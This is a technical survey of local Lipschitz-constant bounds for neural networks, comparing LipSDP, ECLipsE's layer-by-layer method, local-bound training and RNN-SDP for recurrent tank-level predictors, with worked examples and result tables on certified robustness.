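The second experiment compared methods on small networks, because several of the other methods could not handle larger ones. On a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, the local LipSDP bound was tighter than those of FastLip and LipLP. FastLip propagates intervals through the network according to which neurons are on, off or undecided. LipLP is a linear relaxation of LipMIP, an integer program that finds the exact constant. On a random tanh network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output, the local LipSDP bound was also better than that of LiPopt, which uses polynomial optimisation.

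Sampling methods also did well on the ReLU network, including CLEVER, which extrapolates from gradients at random points. With two inputs, random points cover the box densely. These estimates do not certify a bound, and Hashemi and colleagues note that they get worse as networks grow more complex.

### One MNIST image

For the MNIST test, Hashemi and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs. They used Wong and Kolter's robust training method, which bounds the worst-case loss by linear programming, in this case over changes of up to 0.05 in each pixel.

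They then certified one image. Its score vector lies 11.1427 from the nearest point where another class ties with the winner. This distance is the margin divided by √2, so the margin is about 15.76. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the perturbation has length at most 28ε. With a Lipschitz bound L, the decision is safe as long as

28 · L · ε < 11.1427.

The global LipSDP bound is 14.3764. It gives ε = 11.1427 / (28 × 14.3764) = 0.0277.

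With a local bound, L depends on ε too, because the certificate holds only inside the box used to compute L. Hashemi and colleagues use bisection to find the ε at which the certified radius matches the radius of the box.

The search can start between 0.0277, which the global bound certifies, and 0.1, which is too large. At the midpoint, 0.064, the left side of the condition is at least 12.07, so 0.064 becomes the new upper end. At the next midpoint, 0.046, the left side is at most 8.66, so 0.046 becomes the new lower end. The figures 12.07 and 8.66 follow from the final answer, assuming L never falls as the box grows. Ten halvings narrow the search to less than 0.0001. Each step requires new intervals and a new SDP, but the search can stop early because any ε that passes the test is a valid certificate.

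The search ended at a local bound of 6.7529, which is 53% below the global bound. Recomputing the certified change per pixel gives 11.1427 / (28 × 6.7529) = 0.0589, in agreement with the paper. This is 2.13 times the change certified with the global bound, an increase from about 7 to 15 levels on the usual scale of 255 grey levels. Unlike the change certified with the global bound, it also exceeds the 0.05 that the network was trained to withstand.

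However, the global certificate covers some perturbations that the local one does not. The global bound protects against every perturbation with Euclidean length below 11.1427 / 14.3764 = 0.775, including a change of 0.77 in a single pixel. The local box only includes perturbations that change each pixel by at most 0.0589. The factor of 2.13 compares only perturbations that have the same limit on every pixel.

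Hashemi and colleagues report no lower bounds on L or L(X) for this network, so it is unknown how much of the 53% is a real fall in sensitivity.

### What the valid pixel range adds

A box of ±ε around an MNIST image includes invalid images, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. A black pixel has the value 0, so its valid range is 0 to ε, half as wide as −ε to ε. Likewise, a pixel at 1 can only decrease. The interval algorithm accepts any lower and upper limit for each input, so one can cut the box to the valid range before computing the bound. Hashemi and colleagues do not mention doing this.

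Most of an MNIST image is black background. If 80% of the pixels are at 0, and their weights are about as large as the others, cutting the input box to the valid pixel range makes the first layer's intervals 40% narrower. A black pixel can only get brighter, so the cut shortens a neuron's interval at one end, and the sign of the weight determines which. Suppose a ReLU neuron has pre-activation 1 at the original image, with weight 3 on a black pixel, weight 1 on a grey one, and ε = 0.3. The uncut box gives the interval −0.2 to 2.2, so the neuron might switch off. In the cut box, the black pixel can only raise the pre-activation, so the interval is 0.7 to 2.2 and the neuron is always on. With weight −3 on the black pixel, the cut box gives −0.2 to 1.3, and the neuron can still switch off.

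The cut does not change the factor of 28 in the certificate. A perturbation that brightens every black pixel by ε and moves every other pixel by ε still has length 28ε, so any gain comes from a smaller L(X).

Measuring from the centre of the cut box instead of from the image would also shorten the distance. With 80% of the pixels black, every point of the box is within 28ε · √(0.2 + 0.8/4), or 17.7ε, of its centre. If the margin at the centre exceeds √2 · L(X) · 17.7ε, the network assigns one class to the whole box, including the original image. With the same margin and L(X), ε could be 58% larger. The gain would be smaller if L(X) grows with the box, and finding the margin at the centre requires evaluating the network there.

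### Whole test sets, and training with local bounds

One image on one robustly trained network is weak evidence for a typical gain of half. Repeating the search for the 10,000 MNIST test images, at ten steps each, would require solving 100,000 SDPs. Larger studies therefore use bounds that take less compute.

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) start from the global bound, the product of the layers' norms. They compute pre-activation intervals over a ball of fixed radius around each image and find the ReLU neurons that stay off throughout the ball. They then delete these neurons' rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiply the norms of the remaining matrices. Deleting rows or columns never increases a matrix's norm, so the local bound never exceeds the global one. They also need no bisection,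 because the radius is fixed in advance.

Of the two slope bounds, the method ignores α and sets β to 0 for neurons that stay off. Huang and colleagues also considered merging the weight matrices around neurons that are always on, but their derivation then splits the network into several terms whose norms can add up to more than the original product. LipSDP doesn't have this problem, since narrower slope bounds never raise its optimum.

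To give the method more neurons to delete, they replace ReLU with a version that is also constant above a learned threshold. An extra term in the training loss can favor neurons that stay constant. Their worked example has three inputs, two layers that each have weights 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal, thresholds of 1, and an output that adds the three results. The global product bound is 9√3, or 15.59. Around the input (1, −1, 0), with perturbations up to 0.1, the first path stays at its threshold and the second stays at zero. Only the third path can vary, so the local bound is 1.

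This example is simple enough to separate the two sources of the gain. The three paths have maximum slopes of 9, 4 and 1, which all occur together when the inputs are small and positive, so the true global constant is √(81 + 16 + 1) = 9.90. The true local constant is 1. The difference between these constants accounts for 8.90 of the total drop of 14.59 in the bound, and the remaining 5.69 comes from the local bound being closer to its true constant than the global bound is.

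For trained networks, Huang and colleagues report only the bounds. The table gives their results for convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a radius of 36/255 (0.141). TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images but gives no proven guarantee. BCP is an earlier certified method that trains with a global Lipschitz bound.

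| Training method | Global bound | Local bound | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.52 billion | 481 million | 68% |
| Adversarial training | 22,700 | 18,500 | 19% |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 27% |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | 7.89 | 6.68 | 15% |

The largest percentage gain is the least useful, because a bound of 481 million is too large to certify any image. The standard network's certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a proven radius of at least 0.141, is therefore zero. For the BCP network, switching to the local bound after training raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound raised it to 54.3%, and accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 65.7% to 70.7%. The 54.3% is the best of three runs, whose mean was just under 54%.

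On the network trained with local bounds, the global bound alone certifies 51.0% of the test images, and the local bound adds 3.3 percentage points. A radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 1.58 with the global bound and 1.33 with the local one, by the plain margin formula, so only images with margins between those values benefit. For another 35.2% of the images, either the network misclassifies the image or an attack succeeds, so the local bound needs to be computed only for the remaining 13.8%.

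The gains on other data were uneven. On MNIST with a radius of 1.58, the local bound raised certified accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8% when combined with GloRo, an existing training method, but only from 47.9% to 48.7% with BCP. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raised accuracy with BCP from 20.0% to 20.7%. Training with the local bound on CIFAR-10 took about 70 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 26 for BCP.

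These reductions of 2% and 15% are much smaller than the 53% for the single MNIST image. Part of the difference probably comes from the calculation, since a product of norms ignores α and cannot account for cancelling paths. The training also differs, because BCP directly reduces the global bound, so a local calculation can tighten it less. Wong and Kolter's method penalises the worst case near the training images without directly penalising the global constant.

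Shi and colleagues tested a tighter calculation on the first 100 MNIST test images. They measured changes in the input and output by the largest change in any coordinate, which avoids the factor of 28 for pixelwise perturbations. Their method applies linear bounds a second time, to the chain of matrix products that forms the Jacobian. When a ReLU neuron might switch, its slope is an unknown number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an uncertain Jacobian entry. The older method RecurJac bounds this product between two constants, while Shi and colleagues use sloping lines, which they prove are the tightest linear bounds. If time allows, they also split the problem into two cases, with the neuron on or off, and keep the larger bound.

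For a three-layer fully connected network, the average product bound was 3,257. RecurJac gave 1,091, the sloping lines gave 688, and a minute of splitting reduced this to 397. The drop from 3,257 to 1,091 combines lower sensitivity with less slack, because both the input set and the method changed. The remaining drop, by a factor of 2.7, comes entirely from removing slack, because the last three bounds all cover the same small boxes around the same images.

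Splitting helped much less on a convolutional MNIST network, where it lowered the average only from 5,473 to 5,459. On the larger of two TinyImageNet networks, the method reduced a product bound of 87 million to about 25,000. Bounds of that size are still far too loose for useful certificates, since they allow a score to change by almost 100 when every pixel changes by one grey level. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also finds a wide gap between estimated local constants and product bounds, especially for the deep image network ResNet-110, and calls for more research on certified local bounds.

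## Input balls that shrink to a point

LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because its matrix covers all the layers at once, and a local bound needs a new calculation for every input region. Xu and Sivaranjani designed ECLipsE-Gen-Local for this situation. It replaces the large matrix with a sequence of small ones and computes the pre-activation intervals along the way. Its input set is the ball of all inputs within a Euclidean distance δ of a chosen centre.

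### One small problem per layer

For a network with k hidden layers, let Δaᵢ be the difference between two inputs' activations after hidden layer i, and let Sᵢ be the weighted sum of that layer's slope inequalities. Sᵢ is never negative for differences that come from the network, and it involves only Δaᵢ₋₁ and Δaᵢ (with Δa₀ = Δx). If the outputs differ by Δy, LipSDP proves a bound L by showing that

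‖Δx‖² − S₁ − S₂ − … − Sₖ − ‖Δy‖²/L² ≥ 0 for all Δx, Δa₁, …, Δaₖ.

Each Sᵢ links two neighbouring layers, so we can eliminate the layers in order. For a fixed Δa₁, we minimise ‖Δx‖² − S₁ over Δx, and the minimum is a quadratic form Δa₁ᵀM₁Δa₁. Then, for a fixed Δa₂, we minimise Δa₁ᵀM₁Δa₁ − S₂ over Δa₁, which gives a matrix M₂, and so on. Each step uses matrices whose dimensions are no larger than the layer widths.

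*ECLipsE* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two authors on bounds over all inputs, proves that, for given multipliers, the small conditions produced by this elimination hold exactly when the large one does. That version required α = 0 for every neuron, a restriction the local method removes.

The loss comes from how the multipliers are chosen. LipSDP optimises them all together, whereas the layer-by-layer method fixes those of layer i before it reaches the later layers. It picks the ones that minimise the Lipschitz bound from the input to the next layer's pre-activations. This is a sensible target, but the same multipliers may not minimise the bound from the input to the output.

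### From the matrix to the slope bounds

Xu and Sivaranjani call Mᵢ the messenger matrix. Since the sums Sᵢ are never negative for real differences, Mᵢ satisfies

ΔaᵢᵀMᵢΔaᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

which confines the activation differences to an ellipsoid. A neuron in the next layer with incoming weights w has a pre-activation difference of wᵀΔaᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(wᵀMᵢ⁻¹w) times ‖Δx‖, so the square root is a Lipschitz bound for that one neuron. The algorithm starts with M₀ = I and repeats five steps for each hidden layer:

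1. Read a Lipschitz bound for every neuron's pre-activation from the current messenger matrix.
2. Run the ball's centre through the network to get each neuron's pre-activation there.
3. Add and subtract δ times the neuron's Lipschitz bound, which gives its pre-activation interval.
4. Turn the interval into slope bounds α and β.
5. Choose the layer's multipliers and compute the next messenger matrix.

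After the last hidden layer, the bound for the whole network is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WMₖ⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. Only step 2 uses the biases. The 2024 method's PyPI package, *eclipse nn*, needs only the weights because a global bound doesn't depend on the centre.

The network f(x) = tanh(2·tanh(x + 1)) has one neuron per layer. Suppose the input ball has centre 0 and radius δ = 0.5. The first neuron's pre-activation has Lipschitz bound 1 and runs from 0.5 to 1.5, where the largest slope of tanh is β = 0.786. The second neuron's pre-activation then has Lipschitz bound 2 × 0.786 = 1.57 and value 1.52 at the centre. Over the ball it can move from that value by at most 1.57 × 0.5 = 0.79, so it stays between 0.74 and 2.31, which gives β = 0.607. The Lipschitz bound for the whole network is 1.57 × 0.607 = 0.95.

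The global bound is 2, which equals the true global constant. On this range, the bound falls to 0.95 and the true constant falls to 0.74, so the slack grows from 0 to 0.21. This slack comes from step 3, which applies the first neuron's steepest slope over the whole range. Interval arithmetic would find the second pre-activation's exact range, 0.92 to 1.81, and give a final bound of 0.74.

For tanh(2x) − tanh(x) + 1, by contrast, the Lipschitz bound gave the narrower interval because it accounted for some of the cancellation between paths that interval arithmetic ignores. Both intervals are valid, so one can compute both and keep their overlap.

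### Three ways to choose the multipliers

The accurate variant, ECLipsE-Gen-Local-Acc, gives each neuron its own multiplier and solves a small SDP for each layer. The fast variant uses one multiplier for the whole layer, so its SDP has only two unknowns however wide the layer is. If the solver's multipliers fail a check of the matrix condition, the algorithm falls back to a simpler variant for that layer.

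The closed-form variant also uses one multiplier per layer and resets α to 0. The reset removes the term λWᵀDW from the matrix condition, where λ is the multiplier, W the layer's incoming weights and D the diagonal matrix of the products αβ. Removing it loosens the bound only slightly if α or β is close to zero, but can loosen it a lot for neurons that stay on, especially if their incoming weights are large.

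### Run times and bounds on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the variants with global methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. Every local calculation used a ball of radius 1 around the same point. Twenty were ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, and twenty were larger ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons. ELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and decays exponentially towards 0 for negative ones. The table gives the widest and deepest network of each group.

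| Method | 25 layers of 60 ReLU neurons | Time | 70 layers of 120 ELU neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms (global) | 106,596 | – | 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| LipSDP (global) | 7.95 | 417 s | 32,328 | 1,604 s |
| ECLipsE (global) | 34.2 | 44 s | 67,676 | 771 s |
| Accurate (local) | 0.002 | 36 s | 4,764 | 1,431 s |
| Fast (local) | 26.9 | 34 s | 52,767 | 352 s |
| Closed form (local) | 206 | 0.3 s | 28 million | 3.4 s |

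For the larger networks, LipSDP ran on ten-layer pieces, with three processes in parallel, and its final bound was the product of the pieces' bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's computation as exponential in depth, but their timings for 60 neurons grow roughly with the cube of depth. Doubling the depth from 10 to 20 layers raised LipSDP's time from 28 to 211 seconds and ECLipsE's from 16 to 37 seconds. ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) points out, because it keeps only a constant number of matrices at a time.

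The same paper describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's, but notes that methods of this type are not guaranteed to reach LipSDP's optimum. On the random ReLU networks, ECLipsE's bound is 1.2 to 1.4 times LipSDP's with 5 layers, but 4 to 9 times LipSDP's with 25 layers.

This loss can outweigh the benefit of a known input set. In 11 of the 20 ReLU networks, the accurate local bound is larger than the global LipSDP bound. In three, it is also larger than the global ECLipsE bound, for example 35.0 against 28.3 for 15 layers of 10 neurons. Narrower slope bounds gave a worse result in these cases, which cannot happen at LipSDP's optimum. Since a global bound also holds on the ball, one can compute both and keep the smaller.

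On the ELU networks, twelve of the accurate bounds are below 0.01 and the other eight are above 50. For the network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the local bound is 0.00005 and LipSDP's global bound is 443, a ratio of 8.6 million. But in five of the eight networks with large bounds, the local bound exceeds LipSDP's.

This gap probably arises because each layer's bounds affect the next layer's. Narrow intervals bring α and β close together, which gives tight Lipschitz bounds for the next layer's neurons and so keeps their intervals narrow too. The calculation then treats the rest of the network as almost linear. If the intervals start out too wide, the uncertainty grows from layer to layer, and knowing the ball helps little. A slightly better choice of multipliers can determine which happens. In the ReLU network in the table, the accurate variant reached 0.002, while the fast one stopped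 at 26.9.

### How the bound approaches the Jacobian norm

As the ball shrinks to its centre, the local Lipschitz constant of a smooth network approaches the norm of the Jacobian there. The same holds for a piecewise linear network unless the centre lies on a boundary between linear pieces. Automatic differentiation computes this norm quickly, and the norm is a lower bound on the constant over any ball around that point. The certified upper bound can therefore exceed the true constant by at most the difference between the two bounds.

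Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on random networks of 5, 30 and 60 layers with 128 neurons each. The activation was leaky ReLU, which has slope 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs.

| Radius | 5 layers, accurate | 5 layers, fast | 5 layers, closed form | 30 layers, accurate | 60 layers, accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 9.18 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 938,200 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
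| 1/5 | 1.61 | 6.86 | 15.2 | 84,710 | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/25 | 0.946 | 3.29 | 11.5 | 0.00903 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/125 | 0.304 | 0.824 | 10.9 | 0.00211 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00221 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 10.3 | 0.00154 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.00154 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

At the smallest radius, the accurate and fast bounds match the Jacobian norm for all three depths, so they are essentially tight. The bounds for the deeper networks again drop suddenly. For 30 layers, the accurate bound falls by a factor of about nine million between radius 1/5 and radius 1/25. The fast bound drops at a smaller radius, from 67,540 at 1/25 to 0.0069 at 1/125.

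The experiment doesn't show how much of the nine-million-fold drop is a real fall in sensitivity, because its only lower bound for the larger balls is the Jacobian norm at the centre. A rough estimate suggests that little of the drop is real. A large random square matrix multiplies the length of a typical vector by about half the matrix's norm, and switching off half the neurons divides the length by a further √2. With the average layer norm of about 2.24 in the 30-layer network, differences shrink by a factor of roughly 0.79 per layer, or to about 0.001 after 30 layers, which is close to the measured 0.00154. The estimate doesn't depend on the centre, so the Jacobian norm is probably small at most other points too. If so, the bounds of 84,710 and above are almost entirely slack, although a few unusually steep points could make the true constant larger than the estimate.

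In Xu and Sivaranjani's 30-layer results, the accurate bound rises from 0.00211 at radius 1/125 to 0.00221 at radius 1/625, although they say that the estimates decrease monotonically as the radius shrinks. The smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so 0.00211 is also a valid bound for the smaller ball.

The closed-form bound levels off at about 44 times the Jacobian norm for the 5-layer network. In a tiny ball, α and β both equal the neuron's slope at the centre, but resetting α to 0 allows every slope from 0 up to that value, and shrinking the ball further cannot remove this slack. Merging the layers in which every neuron has α = β, the shortcut described earlier, would probably have helped. Nearly all neurons must have had α = β, since the accurate bound had become exact, so the closed-form runs seem to have omitted this step.

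### Where the gain disappears on MNIST

Random networks don't show how small the ball must be for a trained one, so Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the size of the Jacobian at the training images. They then ran the fast variant on balls around 20 points. The table gives the averages and, for each radius, the number of grey levels out of 255 that each pixel can change by if all pixels change equally.

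| Radius | Equal change per pixel | Ordinary training | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.6 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| 1/4 | 2.3 | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| 1/8 | 1.1 | 78.6 | 58.3 |
| 1/16 | 0.57 | 71.7 | 55.5 |
| 1/32 | 0.28 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| 1/64 | 0.14 | 41.3 | 35.9 |
| 1/128 | 0.07 | 25.9 | 17.2 |
| 1/256 | 0.04 | 17.5 | 7.4 |

At radius 1/2, each network has the same bound at all 20 points to at least four decimal places, so the ball's location no longer affects the bound. With ordinary training, the bound is only 0.1% lower at radius 1/8 and 9% lower at 1/16. Cutting it by about half requires a radius of 1/64, which allows each pixel to change by only a seventh of a grey level if all pixels change equally.

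Hashemi and colleagues obtained a similar gain on their MNIST image for a much larger set, a box whose corners lie 1.65 from the centre. Their network was trained to be robust to changes of that kind, and they solved the full SDP with one multiplier per neuron. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

The effect of the Jacobian penalty is clearer on smaller balls. It lowers the bound by 24% at radius 1/2 and by 58% at radius 1/256, as one would expect from a penalty that acts on the slopes at the images themselves.

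Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certified radii for the network with the penalty. For each image, they tried all eight balls and kept the largest radius. The best ball had radius 1/64 for 13 of the 20 images. The average certified radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the average from the product of norms.

Most of that factor comes from the better calculation rather than from knowing the input set. The product of norms is 236.4, while the fast bound is 60.0 at radius 1/2, where the ball has no visible effect. The better calculation alone therefore enlarges the certified radius 3.94 times, and using smaller balls adds a further factor of 1.56. Even the improved radius seems far from the network's real limit, since attacks of length 1/2, about 40 times that radius, succeeded on only 4.25% of the test images.

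### Enclosing operating ranges in a ball

A ball suits robustness certificates, which concern small perturbations of one input vector. Operating ranges form a box, which the method can only handle by enclosing it in a ball. If each of the d components lies between −1 and 1, the corners are √d from the centre, so the smallest enclosing ball has radius √d, or about 3.16 for 10 components and 28 for 784. In the larger ball, a single component can reach ±28 while the others stay at 0.

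We can calculate exactly how much this widens the pre-activation intervals in the first hidden layer. Over the box, a neuron's pre-activation can move by up to the sum of its absolute weights, but over the ball it can move by up to √d times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. The table gives the half-widths of these intervals for a weight vector of length 1.

| Weights | Box, 10 inputs | Ball, 10 inputs | Box, 784 inputs | Ball, 784 inputs |
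|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 3.16 | 3.16 | 28 | 28 |
| Random, normally distributed | about 2.6 | 3.16 | about 22 | 28 |
| One input only | 1 | 3.16 | 1 | 28 |

Using the ball instead of the box widens a neuron's pre-activation range little if the neuron weighs all inputs about equally, and most if it depends on only a few. If the neuron tanh(x + 2) from the hand-worked examples depends on only one of 10 inputs, β is still 0.42 over the box. The pre-activation range over the ball is −1.16 to 5.16, which includes 0, so β returns to 1 and the 58% reduction is lost. With 784 inputs, the range is −26 to 30.

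Unequal ranges make the fit worse. If one sensor varies by ±100 and nine others by ±1, the ball has a radius slightly above 100, and any one input can vary by that much within it.

The ball enclosing all valid MNIST images, with pixels between 0 and 1, has radius 14, which is 28 times the radius at which the gain had already vanished in both trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend a global method such as ECLipsE for large regions, where the local bound is close to the global one and takes longer to compute.

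A box-based method would compute the first layer's intervals from the individual ranges and then continue with interval arithmetic or linear bounds. It could still use the layer-by-layer SDP, because the derivation of the messenger matrix requires slope bounds that hold on the input set but does not depend on the set's shape. Only step 3 would change. In deeper layers, the neuron's Lipschitz bound times √d still gives a valid interval for the box, and the overlap of this interval with the box-based one may be narrower than either. Xu and Sivaranjani did not test this combination.

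Better intervals would not help every network. With 784 inputs and a random weight vector of length 1, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation varies by about ±22 even over the box, so its interval excludes 0 only if the bias is larger than about 22 in magnitude. Full operating ranges are more promising for networks with few inputs, or whose neurons each depend on only a few inputs.

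## A recurrent network that predicts tank levels

Full operating ranges should help most when a network has few inputs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested such a case in 2025, with networks that predict the water levels of three connected tanks from three inflows, each normalised to between −1 and 1. Building these limits into the calculation lowered the Lipschitz bound by only 1.1% on average.

### The tanks and the networks

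Each tank has its own inflow, and the first two tanks each drain into the next. If zᵢ(t) is the level of tank i and qᵢ(t) its inflow, the level one second later is

zᵢ(t+1) = zᵢ(t) + qᵢ(t) + aᵢ₋₁√zᵢ₋₁(t) − aᵢ√zᵢ(t),

where aᵢ depends on the tank's outlet pipe. The first tank has no tank above it, so the third term is missing there. Hamelbeck and Schiffer simulated 1,000 sequences of 100 steps with this formula and used 70% of them for training and 30% for validation.

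On these data they trained 100 recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps in a vector hₜ, its hidden state. If xₜ holds the three inflows at step t and yₜ the three predicted levels, then

hₜ = tanh(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ + b) and yₜ = Vhₜ + c.

The weight matrices Wₕ, Wₓ and V and the biases b and c are the same at every step, so a disturbance passes through Wₕ repeatedly and can grow with time. Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore penalised values of ‖Wₕ‖ above 1 and continued training until the norm was below 1. Since tanh never magnifies a difference, any gap between two hidden states then shrinks at every step where the inflows are the same. Without this condition, the Lipschitz constant would still be finite over a fixed number of steps, but it could grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

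### Unrolling and the initial hidden state

Over N steps, an RNN computes the same function as a feedforward network with N hidden layers that share their weights, where layer t also receives the new inflows xₜ. Rewriting the RNN this way is called unrolling, and it lets Hamelbeck and Schiffer apply LipSDP with few changes. They call the resulting method RNN-SDP.

The unrolled network takes all N inflow vectors and the initial hidden state h₀ as input. Including h₀ matters in model predictive control, where a controller repeatedly restarts the model from an estimate of the current state and uses the predictions to choose its next actions. Each restart introduces a new error in h₀. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, built RNNs with a bound on how strongly the whole input sequence affects the whole output sequence, but Hamelbeck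 and Schiffer point out that this framework does not account for errors in the initial state.

RNN-SDP measures perturbations to the inflows and h₀ together, using a single Euclidean norm. An error of 0.1 in one hidden coordinate therefore counts as much as an error of 0.1 in one normalised inflow. A different weighting would give a different constant.

The output is the prediction at the last step only. To cover a whole sequence, one computes a bound for every length from 1 to N and keeps the largest. Hamelbeck and Schiffer prefer this to stacking all the predictions in one output vector, which they say can understate sensitivity. In their example, perturbations of size 4 and 3 at two steps change the first output by 5 and leave the second unchanged. The ratio for the stacked vectors is 5/5 = 1. But the second perturbation cannot affect the first output, so the ratio for the first step alone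 is 5/4 = 1.25.

The example is correct for that one perturbation, but the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all perturbations. Setting the second perturbation to zero gives a stacked ratio of at least 1.25. The constant for the stacked outputs is never smaller than the constant for any single output, so a single calculation with stacked outputs would give a valid bound for every step, though often a looser one.

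### Slope bounds for every neuron at every step

For two input sequences, the pre-activations at step t differ by Δuₜ = WₕΔhₜ₋₁ + WₓΔxₜ. RNN-SDP proves the bound √ρ by finding multipliers for which

‖VΔh_N‖² − ρ(‖Δh₀‖² + ‖Δx₁‖² + … + ‖Δx_N‖²) + S₁ + … + S_N ≤ 0

for all values of the differences. Here Sₜ is LipSDP's weighted sum of slope inequalities for step t, with Δuₜ and Δhₜ in place of Δu and Δa. The slope bounds enter only through these sums. The global calculation uses α = 0 and β = 1 throughout. With known input limits, each neuron has its own α and β at each step, even though its weights never change.

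To find them, Hamelbeck and Schiffer let every inflow range from −1 to 1. They use the same range for every coordinate of h₀, since tanh never leaves it. They then apply interval arithmetic and the slope rule for tanh one step at a time, as for the layers of a feedforward network. The box for h₁ lies inside the box for h₀, so the intervals at step 2 lie inside those at step 1, and each later step's intervals lie inside those of the step before.

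An RNN with one inflow and one hidden neuron shows how this works:

hₜ = tanh(0.6hₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ), with output hₜ.

The pre-activation interval is ±1.10 at step 1, ±0.98 at step 2, and settles at about ±0.94. The smallest slope α rises from 0.36 to 0.46, but β stays at 1 because every interval contains 0.

At each step, the matrix in the SDP has one row for each inflow and one for each hidden coordinate, and it has further rows for the coordinates of h₀. Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not state the number of hidden neurons. With ten hidden neurons, a 100-step sequence would need 1,310 rows and 1,000 multipliers. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* describes a possible remedy, EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem. The new form has the same optimum but suits first-order methods, which need much less memory than standard SDP solvers.

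### Two searches for a lower bound

To estimate the slack, Hamelbeck and Schiffer also searched for pairs of input sequences with the largest possible ratio of output difference to input difference. The ratio for any pair is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

The random search tried ten million pairs, drawing each sequence uniformly from −1 to 1 and adding Gaussian noise with variance 0.001. The active search used gradient ascent to adjust both the sequence and its perturbation, starting from five random points and keeping the best result. A second version kept the inflows between −1 and 1 and every component of the perturbation within ±0.001. The limit on the perturbation should have little effect on the result, because small perturbations are enough to find the largest Jacobian norm in a convex set.

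The random search always gave a lower estimate of the Lipschitz constant than the active one, and it fell further behind as the sequences got longer. In the one-neuron RNN, a perturbation ten steps before the end reaches the output multiplied by at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Random noise is spread evenly over all the steps, so most of it has almost no effect on the output. For a 100-step sequence, the best of ten million random perturbations would reach only about half the true constant, even if the search tried them all at the network's steepest point. The active search avoided this problem on the tank networks, where its worst pairs of 100-step sequences were identical at first and differed only near the end.

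### A bound 1% too high, then 30%

At length 1, the global RNN-SDP bound was less than 1% above the best value from the active search. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30%. Both the bounds and the search values fell over roughly the first ten steps and then levelled off.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer explain the fall by the stability of the networks, which makes errors in h₀ fade. The one-neuron RNN shows that stability alone is not enough. Its steepest point is where all inflows and h₀ are 0, because every tanh then has slope 1. The squared Lipschitz constant Kₜ for length t follows the recursion

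Kₜ = 0.36Kₜ₋₁ + 0.25, starting from K₀ = 1.

The constants are 0.78, 0.69 and 0.65 for lengths 1, 2 and 3, and they approach 0.625. If the input weight were 1 instead of 0.5, the last term would be 1, and the constants would rise from 1.17 towards 1.25, even with the recurrent weight still at 0.6. Stability ensures the constants level off, but whether they fall or rise first depends on how strongly the inflows act compared with the initial state.

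The bounds on the tank networks were highest for short sequences, where RNN-SDP is most accurate. The 30% gap therefore has little effect on a single bound that covers all lengths. The gap matters for predictions far ahead, where the true sensitivity is lower.

Adding the input limits lowered the bound by 0.8% on average for sequences of 1 to 10 steps, and by 1.2% for 10 to 50 steps. For 50 to 100 steps, Hamelbeck and Schiffer give 1.3% in the text and 1.2% in a figure caption. No reduction in their histogram exceeds about 3%.

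### Why the limits removed so little

The active search found almost the same sensitivity with and without the input limits. At length 1, this nearly proves that the limits hardly lower the true constant. The global constant is less than 1% above the value from the unrestricted search, and the local constant is at least the value from the restricted search, which was only marginally smaller than the unrestricted value.

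For long sequences the evidence is weaker. With the search value scaled to 1, the global bound is 1.30 and the bound with input limits is about 1.28. If both searches found the true constants, the limits removed about 0.017 of the 0.30 slack, or 6%, and nearly all of the reduction came from the calculation rather than from a real fall in the constant. But both searches could have missed the worst case. The bounds and search values are also consistent with a global constant of 1.30 and a local one of 1, a real fall of 23%. That seems unlikely, since the unrestricted search would have had to miss a much steeper region in every or nearly every network.

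Hamelbeck and Schiffer suggest that the most sensitive inputs already lie between −1 and 1, because tanh is steepest at 0. The one-neuron RNN is an extreme case of this. RNN-SDP gives its exact constant at every length, which can be proved using the multipliers K_N/Kₜ. The input limits raise α but don't change the bound, because the steepest point is in the middle of the range and the bound was already exact.

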